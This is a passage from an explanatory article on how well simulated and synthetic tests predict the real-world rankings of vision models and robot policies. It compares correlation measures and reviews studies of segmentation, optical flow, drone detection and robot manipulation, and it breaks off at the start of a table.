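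To find out how common such swaps are, researchers score several models on both real and simulated tests, then summarize how well the two sets of scores agree in a single number. Three such measures are common, and they can give very different impressions of the same data.

### Pearson, Spearman and MMRV

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. If model i scores Rᵢ in reality and Sᵢ in simulation, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all models, it is

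r = Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √( Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² )

The result is 1 if the points lie on a rising line, −1 if they lie on a falling line and 0 if there is no linear relation. *Spearman correlation* applies the same formula to the models' ranks, so only their order counts.

*Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) also takes account of how much each ranking mistake matters. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced it for robots, whose rankings are the subject of the next section. If simulation puts models i and j in the wrong order, their violation is the gap between their real scores, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|. If the order is right, the violation is zero. MMRV is the average over all N models of each model's largest violation:

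MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

Suppose three models score 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 in reality and 0.50, 0.30 and 0.40 in simulation. The real scores differ from their average by 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and the simulated scores differ from theirs by 0.1, −0.1 and 0. The products of these differences add up to 0.01, and the squares add up to 0.02 for each set, so the Pearson correlation is 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5. The ranks are 1, 2, 3 in reality and 1, 3, 2 in simulation, so the Spearman correlation is also 0.5. Only the second and third models are in the wrong order, and their real scores are 0.1 apart. The largest violation for each model is 0, 0.1 and 0.1 respectively, and the mean of these, the MMRV, is 0.2 / 3 = 0.067.

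If the real scores were 0.80, 0.61 and 0.60, the Spearman correlation would still be 0.5, but MMRV would fall to 0.007 because the two misranked models are nearly equal. Pearson correlation can be too strict, since choosing a model doesn't require a linear relationship between simulated and real scores. Simulated scores of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.20 would put the original three models in the right order, but the Pearson correlation would be 0.92.

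Pearson correlation can also be far too lenient. Suppose four models score 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.20 in reality and 0.58, 0.59, 0.60 and 0.10 in simulation. The simulation reverses the order of the top three, but the Pearson correlation is 0.998 because the one very weak model dominates the calculation. The Spearman correlation is 0.2, and MMRV is only 0.0125 because the top three models' real scores are so close. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) uses all three measures, which seems wise. None of them measures how closely simulated scores match real ones, since subtracting 0.1 from every simulated score would leave all three unchanged.

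### Good models tend to be good everywhere

As with ImageNet-C's artificial weather, a high correlation between simulated fog and real fog may only reflect how good the models are in general.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Let g be a detector's general accuracy. Its score in real fog is g + r, where r is its particular strength or weakness in real fog, and its score in simulated fog is g + s. Suppose r and s are completely unrelated, so the simulated fog reveals nothing about how a detector handles the real thing. The correlation between the two scores is still

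var(g) / √( (var(g) + var(r)) · (var(g) + var(s)) )

If g has a standard deviation of 10 points across the detectors, and r and s each have one of 5 points, the correlation is 100 / 125 = 0.8. A test on clear photographs that measured only g would have a correlation of 10 / √125 = 0.89 with the real foggy scores. The simulated fog would therefore be a worse predictor than the clear photographs, even though its correlation looks high.

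The correlation also depends on which models the researchers include. If a team has narrowed its choice to detectors of similar quality, so that g varies by only 2 points, the correlation in this example drops from 0.8 to 0.14. Such a team learns very little from a correlation that includes much weaker models.

A synthetic test has to predict performance under the shift better than an ordinary test on real photographs does, or at least improve the prediction when a tester uses both. For fog, the tester can check for this improvement by predicting models' scores on real foggy photographs from their ordinary scores alone, then from their ordinary and synthetic scores together, and comparing the errors on models left out of the fit.

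### Forty segmentation models in bad weather

In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) took 40 publicly available segmentation models trained only on Cityscapes and scored each one on ordinary Cityscapes photographs, synthetic images of a new condition and real photographs of that condition. The real photographs came from ACDC for fog, rain, snow and night, and from the Indian Driving Dataset for Indian roads. The researchers then calculated whether the Cityscapes scores or the synthetic-image scores correlated better with the scores on real photographs of the new condition.

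Loiseau and colleagues generated the synthetic images with a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, rather than a 3D renderer. They first trained an add-on network that made Stable Diffusion turn Cityscapes label maps into street scenes. They then supplied the label map of a Cityscapes test photograph and a caption that ended with the new condition, such as "in fog" or "in india". The label map served as the correct answer for the new picture. They used no real images of the new conditions, although Stable Diffusion's original training data very probably included foggy and Indian street photographs.

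These are the Pearson correlations between synthetic and real scores, for the default generator and for SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion:

| Real condition | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Rain | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Indian roads | 0.71 | 0.93 |

These correlations are all respectable, but the synthetic images did not always beat ordinary Cityscapes scores as a predictor. The ordinary scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the scores in real fog, so the default generator's foggy images predicted those scores no better than clear photographs did. The two predictors were also about equally good for Indian roads. The synthetic images were clearly better in snow and at night. Their correlation at night was more than double the ordinary one, which must therefore have been below 0.43.

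The synthetic images helped most where the ordinary test was least useful, such as at night, when daytime scores are a poor guide to which model will cope. Fog in ACDC changes the models' ranking only a little, so scores on clear photographs already predict the ranking in fog well. About 500 synthetic images were enough to give a stable correlation.

Fog allows the widest comparison of methods:

| Test images | Correlation with scores in real fog |
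|---|---|
| Cityscapes with the ImageNet-C fog filter | 0.70 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.77 |
| Unaltered Cityscapes | 0.78 |
| Cityscapes with physics-based fog | 0.82 |
| SDXL | 0.89 |

The ImageNet-C filter gave a worse prediction than the unaltered, clear photographs. The physics-based fog, which is the closest of these to what a 3D simulator does, improved the prediction by only 0.04 over the clear photographs.

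FID, the statistical measure of realism, was a poor guide to which images best predicted models' scores in real conditions. Physics-based fog had an FID of 182.8 against real fog, hardly better than unaltered Cityscapes (184.8) and worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5 (163.3). It still predicted the scores better than either. Night images from TSIT, an older generator trained on real photographs of the target conditions, had a worse FID than unaltered daytime photographs (254.2 against 236.5), but scores on them had a correlation of 0.83 with scores on real night images.

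The averages hide large differences between kinds of object. For people, the correlation was 0.72 at night but 0.52 in rain. For bicycles on Indian roads it was −0.16, and for walls in fog it was 0.03. Loiseau and colleagues point out that bicycles are rare in the Indian photographs, which would make those scores unreliable. Either way, this test is a poor basis for choosing a model mainly to detect cyclists in India.

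Forty models is a large sample for a study like this, but the models aren't independent, because eight are versions of SegFormer and many others share the same backbone network. Even with independent models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.85 would run from about 0.73 to 0.92, so small differences between generators could easily be due to chance. The large advantage at night is much harder to explain that way.

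Loiseau and colleagues also tested whether synthetic images could rank the models by how well they flag unknown objects. They used Stable Diffusion to insert objects such as bathtubs and penguins into Cityscapes photographs, then compared the models' results on these images with their results on photographs of real unexpected objects. The correlations were consistently around 0.8 with 656 images that people had picked for realism, and somewhat weaker with all 23,040 automatically generated images. There was no clear difference between the two sets when they were used for training, so poor images apparently do more harm in a test than in training.

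### Rankings in rendered worlds

The night result supports synthetic testing in general but can't validate a 3D simulator. A caption such as "in fog" doesn't specify how dense the fog is, and Stable Diffusion makes different errors from a simulator such as CARLA. The direct evidence on rendered scenes is older and concerns simpler algorithms.

Kaneva, Torralba and Freeman (2011), in *Evaluation of Image Features Using a Photorealistic Virtual World*, compared image descriptors. A descriptor turns a small patch of a picture into a list of numbers, so that a program can recognise the same point in another picture. The researchers bought a detailed 3D model of the Statue of Liberty, rendered 625 images of it and compared the results with an existing set of real photographs of the statue. The scores below measure how well each descriptor separates matching patches from non-matching ones, where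 1 is perfect:

| Images | HOG | SIFT | GLOH | DAISY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statue of Liberty, rendered | 0.896 | 0.950 | 0.955 | 0.959 |
| Statue of Liberty, photographs | 0.885 | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.953 |
| Notre Dame, photographs | 0.898 | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.964 |

The rendered statue gives the same ranking as the real one, but so do photographs of a different structure, Notre Dame. Kaneva and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that rankings change little with image content. The Notre Dame result also makes the match between the real and rendered statues weak evidence that the rendering is faithful.

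Changing one condition at a time produced more useful rankings. In a virtual city, DAISY and GLOH coped best with changes in sunlight, but GLOH did no better than SIFT when the viewpoint changed. On the virtual statue, DAISY was better than SIFT for small camera movements and worse for large ones. An average score would hide these differences. However, the real photographs mixed changes in light, viewpoint and camera, so they could not confirm any of these rankings.

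Research on *optical flow*, the estimated movement of every pixel from one video frame to the next, examined how rendering affects the errors themselves. Meister and Kondermann (2011), in *Real versus realistically rendered scenes for optical flow evaluation*, compared a real scene with rendered versions of it. Meister (2014), in *On Creating Reference Data for Performance Analysis in Image Processing*, describes the experiment in detail. A wooden block stood on a turntable that rotated by half a degree per frame. Meister rebuilt the scene from measurements and photographs of the materials, then removed one realistic effect after another:

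| Scene | Average error in pixels |
|---|---|
| Real | 0.48 |
| Most realistic rendering | 0.39 |
| Without shiny highlights | 0.38 |
| With a simpler matt material as well | 0.36 |
| Without shadows or bounced light as well | 0.29 |

The task became easier as the rendering became simpler. Most of the renderings were hard to tell from the real scene by eye, yet the errors differed measurably and occurred in different places. Even on flat surfaces, the pattern of errors in the realistic rendering often did not match that in the real scene.

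Meister ran the algorithm with four smoothing settings, so his results also provide a small ranking test. The setting with the lowest error on the real scene also had the lowest error, or tied for it, in every rendering except the crudest. But the margins were only about 0.01 pixels, and the test only compared settings of one algorithm.

Güssefeld, Kondermann and colleagues (2014), in *Are reflectance field renderings appropriate for optical flow evaluation?*, measured how real materials reflect light from many directions. They compared three optical flow results on the renderings and on matching real images, and concluded that rendering is valid for such tests "only if modeled carefully". Güssefeld, Honauer and Kondermann (2016), in *Creating Feasible Reflectance Data for Synthetic Optical Flow Datasets*, report that in such earlier work the results of various flow methods did not distinguish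 the best renderings from real scenes, but that the measurements and rendering took substantial resources. If algorithms perform the same on both kinds of image, their ranking should also be the same, at least for those scenes.

Benchmark makers have sometimes relied on much weaker evidence. Sintel, an optical flow benchmark made from an animated film, has image and motion statistics between those of two sets of real clips. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Human Pose, Shape and Action* page concludes from this that the film is similar enough to real video to serve as a benchmark. Similar statistics make it more plausible that algorithms would rank similarly on the film and on real video, but confirming this requires running the same algorithms on both.

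### Two drone tests with opposite results

Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, reported two such comparisons for drone images. The ranking held in one and failed in the other. Four of the seven researchers work for Avant Robotics, and a company in this field has an interest in synthetic tests working, so the published failure is more credible.

The first test was to find debris on roads. The researchers took frames from real drone videos and had Nano Banana Pro, an image generator from Google, add debris to them. Another model and then a person rejected poor images, and people drew and cross-checked the boxes around the debris. The final set had 200 synthetic images, and the real set, which the researchers collected separately, had 76. Both contained about 5.5 pieces of debris per image. These are the results for four systems that take text instructions,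 scored by F1, which combines missed objects and false alarms into one number from 0 to 1:

| System | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 |

The four systems rank in the same order on the real and synthetic images, so the Spearman correlation is 1 and MMRV is 0. A random order would match one time in 24. Zhi and colleagues resampled the images 10,000 times and counted a pair of systems as resolved only if the 95% intervals for both the real and the synthetic difference excluded zero. Three of the six pairs were resolved, all with Gemini ahead, and none was clearly reversed. When they cut the synthetic set to 76 images, Gemini always stayed first, but the complete order matched the real one in only 71% of the samples.

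The study therefore mainly shows that Gemini came first on both the real and the synthetic images. Gemini led by 0.20 on the real images and might also have come first on an ordinary detection test, but the study has no such baseline. Google makes both Gemini and the image generator, which can't explain Gemini's lead on real images but could be one reason its score fell the least on synthetic ones.

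All four systems raised more false alarms on the synthetic images. Rex-Omni's rose from 1.9 to 10.2 per image, while its correct detections hardly changed. The synthetic images are edited real frames, so running Rex-Omni on the unedited frames would show whether the editing caused the extra false alarms.

The second test used four detectors trained on VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs, and eight traffic classes such as cars, vans and pedestrians. The real set was VisDrone's own 1,610 test images. The synthetic set had 446 images of fires, illegal fishing, illegal parking, water rescues and street vending, made with a company's internal generator whose workings the researchers could not examine. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 100:

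| Detector | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.45 | 26.37 |
| RF-DETR | 19.13 | 39.12 |
| YOLO11m | 18.99 | 31.37 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.25 | 31.23 |

Faster R-CNN fell from first place to last, reversing three of the six preferences. The Spearman correlation is −0.2 and the Pearson correlation is −0.46. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, MMRV is only 0.018, but the real scores are so close together that even a completely reversed ranking would have had the same MMRV. A low MMRV is therefore reassuring only if the models' real scores are spread out.

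Because the gaps are small, a team that chose RF-DETR based on the synthetic test would have lost only 1.3 points of average precision on real photographs compared with Faster R-CNN. Zhi and colleagues did not resample the images in this test, so it isn't clear that Faster R-CNN's lead would hold on a second set of photographs.

They also compared the company's synthetic images with 194 real photographs of the same five kinds of scene. For each kind, they found the size below which a quarter of the real objects fell. Only 0.78% of the synthetic objects were that small in the fishing scenes, 1.05% in the parking scenes and 0.35% in the rescue scenes. Pedestrians appeared in 81% of the real parking photographs and in none of the synthetic ones.

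Larger objects are usually easier to detect, which fits the higher synthetic scores. Some detectors may benefit more than others from the larger size, but Zhi and colleagues do not claim that size caused the reversal. The two test sets also showed different kinds of scene, so real photographs of fishing and street vending might also have changed the ranking. Running the four detectors on the 194 real photographs would help separate these explanations, although the set is small.

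### Choosing between versions of one model

Developers also rank versions of a single network. During training they save many versions, called checkpoints, and choose one by its score on a *validation set*, a small collection of images kept out of training. These images usually come from the same source as the training images, so the chosen checkpoint may not be the best one for images from other sources.

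*Synthetic Data as Validation* (2023) uses a varied set of synthetic tumours in medical scans to choose model checkpoints. These checkpoints tended to do better on scans from new sources than those chosen with real tumours from the original source. Using synthetic tumours for validation also leaves all the real ones available for training.

The checkpoints share one design and one set of training data, so general accuracy is less likely to explain this result than it is to explain a correlation across 40 different models. But the synthetic set was also more varied than the small real one. The developers might have chosen a checkpoint equally well using a large, varied set of real scans, if they had had one.

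### Where rankings have held

Across these studies, synthetic tests ranked models better than ordinary ones most clearly when the ordinary images were a poor guide to the new condition, as with daytime photographs for night driving or scans from a single source. For milder shifts such as ACDC's fog, clear-weather photographs ranked the models about as well as images from the default generator.

A simulated test is more likely to rank two models correctly when the real gap between them is large, because a moderate error in the simulation can't close it. Gemini kept its lead when the test switched to synthetic debris, while the four closely matched VisDrone detectors changed order. Even a large gap doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, however. PETR lost its 7-point lead when a generator restyled the digital twin's images.

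Simulated tests probably also rank models more accurately when their content matches the real images. The synthetic debris was in real drone frames and as dense as the real debris, whereas the images that changed the detector ranking had too few small objects. However, no study here varied object size alone, and the two drone tests also differed in their tasks, models and generators. A 3D simulator is well suited to testing the effect of object size because it can render the same streets from several drone heights. A tester could rank the detectors at each height and compare the rankings with those from real photographs taken at the same heights.

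There is least evidence on whether rendered scenes rank current neural networks correctly. The best-designed study tested segmentation models from 2023 or earlier on images from a diffusion model. The studies of rendered scenes mostly tested hand-designed algorithms, and the twin in South Korea was used to rank only three detectors. None of these studies tested whether a 3D simulator predicts the ranking of modern detectors in real fog or darkness better than ordinary clear photographs do.

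## Whether simulated tests predict how camera-guided robots perform

Some of the largest comparisons of current neural networks in simulation and reality come from robotics. Robot developers have to run real trials anyway, and the result is usually easy to judge, such as whether a mug is on a plate. One comparison from June 2026 includes 1,115 real trials, whereas Leclerc and colleagues photographed ten scenes per object.

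The *policy*, the network that controls the robot, outputs a small movement. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats until the robot finishes the task or runs out of time.

### How small errors build up

A visual difference that hardly matters for classifying single pictures can matter a lot for a robot. A classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next, but when a policy makes a mistake, the robot's hand ends up in the wrong place, and the next picture may show a situation that was rare in the training data. If a task takes 300 movements and each has a 0.1% chance of ruining it, the robot succeeds in 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%, of trials. If the simulated images raise that chance to 0.2%, the success rate falls to 55%. The real effect may be smaller because policies can correct some of their mistakes.

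Physics and control also differ between simulation and reality. A mug may slip from a real gripper but not from a simulated one, and a real arm may lag behind its commands. A gap in success rates therefore doesn't show whether the images or the physics caused it.

Replaying a real robot's recorded movements in simulation tests the geometry and the contact between objects separately from the images, because no policy uses the images. In *ROBOSNAP*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt scenes from single photographs and replayed a real robot's movements in five of them. The simulated robot completed the task in all five, compared with two of five for a rival method. Both methods had produced stable reconstructions of these five scenes, so the result may not hold for harder ones. To check the images alone, a tester could give the policy a real and a simulated picture of the same robot position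 and compare the movements it outputs.

Failure agreement between simulated and real tests is hard to measure because a real robot can succeed once and fail the next time under the same conditions. If it succeeds 60% of the time, two real trials have the same outcome only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, and even a perfect simulator would match a real trial only that often. Robot studies therefore usually compare success rates averaged over many trials.

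### From navigation to robot arms

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this kind with Habitat, a simulator for robots that move through buildings. They scanned a laboratory and tested nine navigation models in the real room and its virtual copy. With the settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18.

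Much of the problem came from the simulator's physics. Simulated robots that hit a wall slid along it, and the models had learned to use this as a shortcut. Changing the simulator's settings raised the correlation between simulated and real performance to 0.844. The researchers used the same real trials to choose the settings and to measure the improvement, so the new figure is probably somewhat too high.

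The 2024 paper that introduced MMRV, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, presented SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests for robot arms. The policies it tested had been trained on real images, so the researchers made the simulator look like the real camera's view. They put a photograph behind the simulated robot and objects and took surface textures from photographs. They also adjusted the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements closely. Simulated and real success rates were strongly correlated, but the policies included early training checkpoints as well as finished models, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The background photograph is also correct from only one camera position.

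REALM (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) renders the whole scene in 3D, so a tester can move the camera and the lights. It covers seven robot skills and 15 kinds of change, and its developers checked it against real trials. PolaRiS (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs real scenes from short videos with Gaussian splatting. Before testing the policies, its developers train them briefly on simulated demonstrations so that they adapt to the simulator's images.

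That extra training seems to matter a great deal. Ranawaka and colleagues tested the same policies without it in both PolaRiS and their own system, SimFoundry. SimFoundry's simulated scores had an average Pearson correlation of 0.911 with the real ones, while the correlation for PolaRiS was more than 0.59 lower, so at most about 0.32. The comparison favours SimFoundry because it leaves out a step that PolaRiS relies on, but it shows how much the agreement between simulated and real scores can depend on how the policies are prepared.

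### Five policies in three simulators

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* tests three existing simulators, VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM, using five vision-language-action policies: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7. The researchers set up nine tabletop tasks, such as picking up objects and opening or closing things, on a real robot arm and matched them in the simulators, though SIMPLER covers only seven of the nine.

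They changed four things:

- *Vision*: blur, contrast, and the colour and other properties of the light.
- *Layout*: the positions of objects.
- *Language*: the wording of the instruction.
- *Behaviour*: the object to be handled, which is replaced with an unfamiliar one.

Each combination of policy, task and change had 20 simulated trials and five real ones. In total there were 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real trials. These are the Spearman correlations between the simulated and real rankings of the five policies:

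| Change | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Layout | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Language | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| New objects | 0.5 | – | 0.7 |

REALM has the best average (0.70), followed by VLA-Arena (0.58) and SIMPLER (0.40). For visual changes, SIMPLER is slightly ahead of REALM and correctly ranks GR00T N1.7 as the best policy, while REALM ranks it second. But SIMPLER makes a more serious mistake by ranking GR00T N1.6 second when it came fourth in real tests, and its MMRV for visual changes is 0.102, compared with 0.046 for REALM.

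With only five policies, these correlations are weak evidence. Five policies can be ranked in 120 different orders. One matches the real order exactly, and four others swap a single pair of neighbours, which gives a correlation of 0.9. A random order would therefore reach 0.9 or more 5 times in 120, for a two-sided p-value of about 0.08, and would reach 0.6 or more 17.5% of the time. Only a perfect match falls below the usual 5% threshold, and only one of the 11 rankings in the table is a perfect match.

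The ranking from real trials is uncertain too. Each policy had about 45 real trials per change, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of at least 7.5 percentage points. The difference between two such policies has a standard error of about 10.5 points, so policies within that margin of each other could easily swap places if someone repeated the trials.

The published rankings also allow a check on whether the visual tests measure anything specific to vision. If they do, they should predict the real ranking under visual changes better than the layout tests do. The opposite happened in all three simulators:

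| Simulated test | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision test against real visual changes | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Layout test against real visual changes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

This could be chance, since all three comparisons use the same five policies and the same real results. But it fits the earlier concern that a simulated test of one condition may mostly measure each model's general ability. The study gives no baseline from unaltered scenes, so it can't show whether simulating a change of lighting adds any information beyond an ordinary simulated test.

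### Which changes hurt a policy most

The study also measures sensitivity agreement. For a given policy in a given simulator (or in reality), let S_d be the success rate under change d, and let S_max and S_min be the highest and lowest success rates among all the changes tested. The *normalised sensitivity* is

I_d = (S_max − S_d) / (S_max − S_min)

The least damaging change gets a sensitivity of 0 and the most damaging one gets 1. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of trials with visual changes, 55% with reworded instructions, 45% with a new layout and 30% with new objects. Its sensitivities are 0, 0.17, 0.5 and 1.

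A second policy with success rates of 60%, 59.5%, 58.5% and 57% would have exactly the same sensitivities, although none of the changes affects it much. The formula also leaves out the success rate in the unaltered scene. A value of 0 for vision therefore means only that the other changes lowered the success rate more, and the rate may still have dropped by many percentage points when the light changed.

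These are the averages over the five policies:

| Change | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.540 |
| Layout | 0.679 | 0.644 | 1.000 | 0.670 |
| Language | 0.241 | 0.473 | 0.031 | 0.340 |
| New objects | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.297 | – |

REALM correctly ranks all four changes by how much they hurt performance. In SIMPLER, visual changes look more damaging than reworded instructions, but reworded instructions did more damage on the real robot. SIMPLER has no test with new objects, so its layout value in the table is on a different scale and isn't directly comparable with the real one.

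REALM's result is encouraging, but it is only one correct ordering of four changes, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The study calculates its correlation of 0.924 from 20 values, four for each policy, but those values aren't independent, because new objects were the worst change for every policy and visual changes were the mildest for nearly all of them.

The order also depends on how large the researchers made each change. They altered REALM's layout test because the original moved only the objects around the one to be grasped. REALM's good layout results therefore apply to the altered version.

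The study concludes that a simulator's fidelity matters more than whether its objects match the real ones. In a task where the robot puts a banana in a box, replacing the banana with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot or a cucumber changed the policies' success rates but not their ranking. This supports the conclusion for similar long objects in one task, but it doesn't show which kind of fidelity matters, because the three simulators differ in their graphics, physics and control.

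### Training in the simulator before testing

A policy that has trained on real images may do badly in a simulator simply because rendered images are unfamiliar. To reduce this effect, the researchers fine-tuned each policy on a few demonstrations in REALM and tested it there again:

| Agreement with the real robot | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average Spearman correlation of rankings | 0.700 | 0.875 |
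| Average Pearson correlation of success rates | 0.785 | 0.878 |
| Average MMRV | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Average error in sensitivity | 0.110 | 0.041 |

Fine-tuning on ten demonstrations per task worked best overall. With 20, the simulated sensitivities matched the real ones less well than without fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the policies had begun to memorise the tasks, which made them less sensitive to changes such as a reworded instruction. Fine-tuning can also make a policy worse at a task, as it did when the π policies had to stack a cube.

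A developer using this method has to know how many demonstrations to use. The researchers could see that ten were better than 20 because they had real results to compare with, but a team that uses simulation to avoid real trials wouldn't have them. The gain may also be smaller for new policies or tasks, because the researchers used the same real results to compare the different amounts and to measure the gain. A fairer test would choose the amount using some policies and measure the agreement between simulated and real results on others.

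Testers also have to exclude the test conditions from the demonstrations, or those conditions would no longer be out-of-distribution for the fine-tuned policy.

### High correlations from simulator developers

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldComposer*, report one of the highest correlations. Their system turns a panoramic photograph of a room into a simulated scene and generates variations of it. They tested four policies on setting out tableware, opening a microwave and folding cloth. The trials had four levels of difficulty: familiar conditions, a new scene, a new object, and both together. The new scenes differ in lighting, textures, furniture and style, but the table stays the same, so most of the change is visual.

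With success rates averaged over the tasks, the four policies at four levels give 16 pairs of simulated and real results, which have a Pearson correlation of 0.91. The simulated and real rankings of the policies match at every level, except for one tie in simulation. In both, ACT beats Diffusion Policy in familiar conditions but loses to it in new scenes, a reversal that a test of general ability alone would not have shown.

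The simulated and real losses are less alike. This table shows how many percentage points each policy lost compared with familiar conditions, calculated from the published success rates:

| Policy | New scene, simulated | New scene, real | New object, simulated | New object, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 28 | 42 | 38 | 33 |
| Diffusion Policy | 7 | 27 | 31 | 33 |
| SmolVLA | 6 | 8 | 30 | 25 |
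| π0 | 6 | 5 | 28 | 17 |

In simulation, a new scene appears to have little effect on Diffusion Policy, but on the real robot it cuts the success rate from 60% to 33%. For ACT, new objects hurt performance more than new scenes in simulation, but the reverse is true on the real robot. A developer who relied on the simulator would therefore collect more objects instead of addressing the larger problem of new scenes.

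Averaging over the tasks hides further errors, because an underestimate on one task partly cancels an overestimate on another. When both the scene and the object were new, π0 set out tableware in 51% of simulated trials and 85% of real ones, but folded cloth in 50% of simulated trials and 35% of real ones.

Lu and colleagues tested different trained networks in simulation and on the real robot. They trained one set of policies on 100 simulated demonstrations per task and tested it in simulation, then trained another set on 50 real demonstrations per task and tested it on the real robot. The correlation of 0.91 therefore shows that the same training methods did well in both settings. It doesn't show whether a network trained on real images would get a useful score in their simulator, which is what a developer with a finished robot needs to know.

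The system's navigation test ran the same policy in a real home and its virtual copy. The robot found its target in 12 of 20 simulated trials and 10 of 20 real ones. With so few trials, the simulated success rate could be anywhere from about 20 percentage points too low to 40 points too high.

Ranawaka and colleagues tested the same policies in SimFoundry and on real robots, so their average correlation of 0.911 is more relevant to testing finished policies. The tasks were also varied, and some needed several steps or two arms. They tested five general-purpose policies on four easier tasks without further training, but only three policies on three harder tasks, after fine-tuning each policy on 50 real demonstrations per task.

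A correlation based on three policies means very little, because three pairs of unrelated scores would have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.9, positive or negative, about 29% of the time. Agreement across seven tasks is much more convincing than a high correlation on any one of them. But the test compares policies in copies of the original scenes, so it doesn't show whether SimFoundry can predict the effect of moving the camera or dimming the lights.

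Scoring the steps of each task separately raised the average correlation from 0.90 to 0.95. Suppose a robot has to open a drawer, put a marker inside and close it. If most policies fail at the last step, their overall success rates are all near zero and can't be ranked reliably, but their scores on the first two steps still differ.

### A ranking that barely carried over

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) report a much less favourable comparison in *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment*, though low success rates are a problem in it. They presented PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5, which uses a neural network to estimate from a video how far a robot has got with its task. They applied it to videos from RoboDojo, a benchmark with simulated and real tests, and compared how nine policies ranked in each. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.58 for success rate and 0.18 for the furthest progress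 a policy made. They conclude that simulated performance can't stand in for real performance.

The success rates are too low to support such a strong conclusion. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 17.1% of real trials, and the other eight succeeded in less than 5%. The percentages imply about 170 real trials for most of the policies, so those eight succeeded between zero and eight times each. Only five successes separate second place from joint sixth. The one clear difference in the real trials was between π0.5 and the rest, and π0.5 also came first in simulation.

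Progress should distinguish weak policies better, yet its correlation is even lower, partly because many of the policies are again close together. Six of the nine averaged 27% to 32% on the real robot. The network that estimates progress may also make different mistakes on simulated and real videos. Spirit v1.5's result is harder to dismiss, because it reached 29.7% on the real robot, about the same as the middle group, but only 15.0% in simulation, by far the lowest of the nine.

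The simulated and real rankings also come from largely different sets of tasks, and only six tasks have comparable versions in both. In these six, policies generally made less progress on the real robot, especially when hanging mugs or inserting tubes. The gap was smaller for simpler tasks such as stacking bowls. Simulating tube insertion requires accurate contact physics as well as accurate images, so the study doesn't show whether the images caused the gap.

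### Why the results differ so much

The headline correlations use different measures and compare different things:

| Study | What the correlation compares | Scenes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Four training methods at four difficulty levels | Copies of a real workspace, with variations | Pearson, 0.91 |
| Ranawaka and colleagues | Three to five policies per task, on seven tasks | Copies of the real scenes | Pearson, 0.911 |
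| Zhang and colleagues | Ten tasks with one type of policy | Copies of the real scenes | Pearson, 0.887 |
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (REALM, no fine-tuning) | Five policies under four changes | Matched tasks | Spearman, 0.70 |
| Liu and colleagues | Nine policies | Mostly different tasks | Spearman, 0.18 to 0.58 |

Some of the gap comes from which correlation is used. For the nine RoboDojo policies, the same success rates give a Spearman correlation of 0.58 and a Pearson correlation of 0.71, because π0.5 scores far higher than the rest. Some of the gap also comes from how much the success rates vary. In Lu and colleagues' test, real success rates range from 10% to 87%, partly because the difficulty levels are so different. A simulator that captured only the fact that new objects are harder than familiar ones would still produce a positive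 correlation.

Zhang and colleagues' correlation across ten tasks shows whether simulated tests predict which tasks are hard. Because they used one type of policy, it doesn't show whether the tests predict which of two policies will perform better, which a developer choosing between them needs to know.

Matching the simulated scene to the real one probably helps, since the three highest correlations all come from copies of real workspaces. But each of those three tests was run by the simulator's own developers, who can keep improving a simulator until it agrees with their robot and have little reason to publish one that doesn't. This advantage can't be separated from the effect of better scene matching using the existing data. An outside team could separate them by testing the same new policies in several of these simulators, with scenes that none of the developers had seen.

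### Moving the camera and changing the light

Zhang and colleagues measured visual changes separately on a real robot. They took π0.5 policies fine-tuned on real demonstrations and tested them on ten tasks, with 30 trials per task for each change. They then tested policies trained on a mixture of 60% real and 40% simulated demonstrations. The table shows the average success rates:

| Condition | Real demonstrations only | Real and simulated demonstrations |
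|---|---|---|
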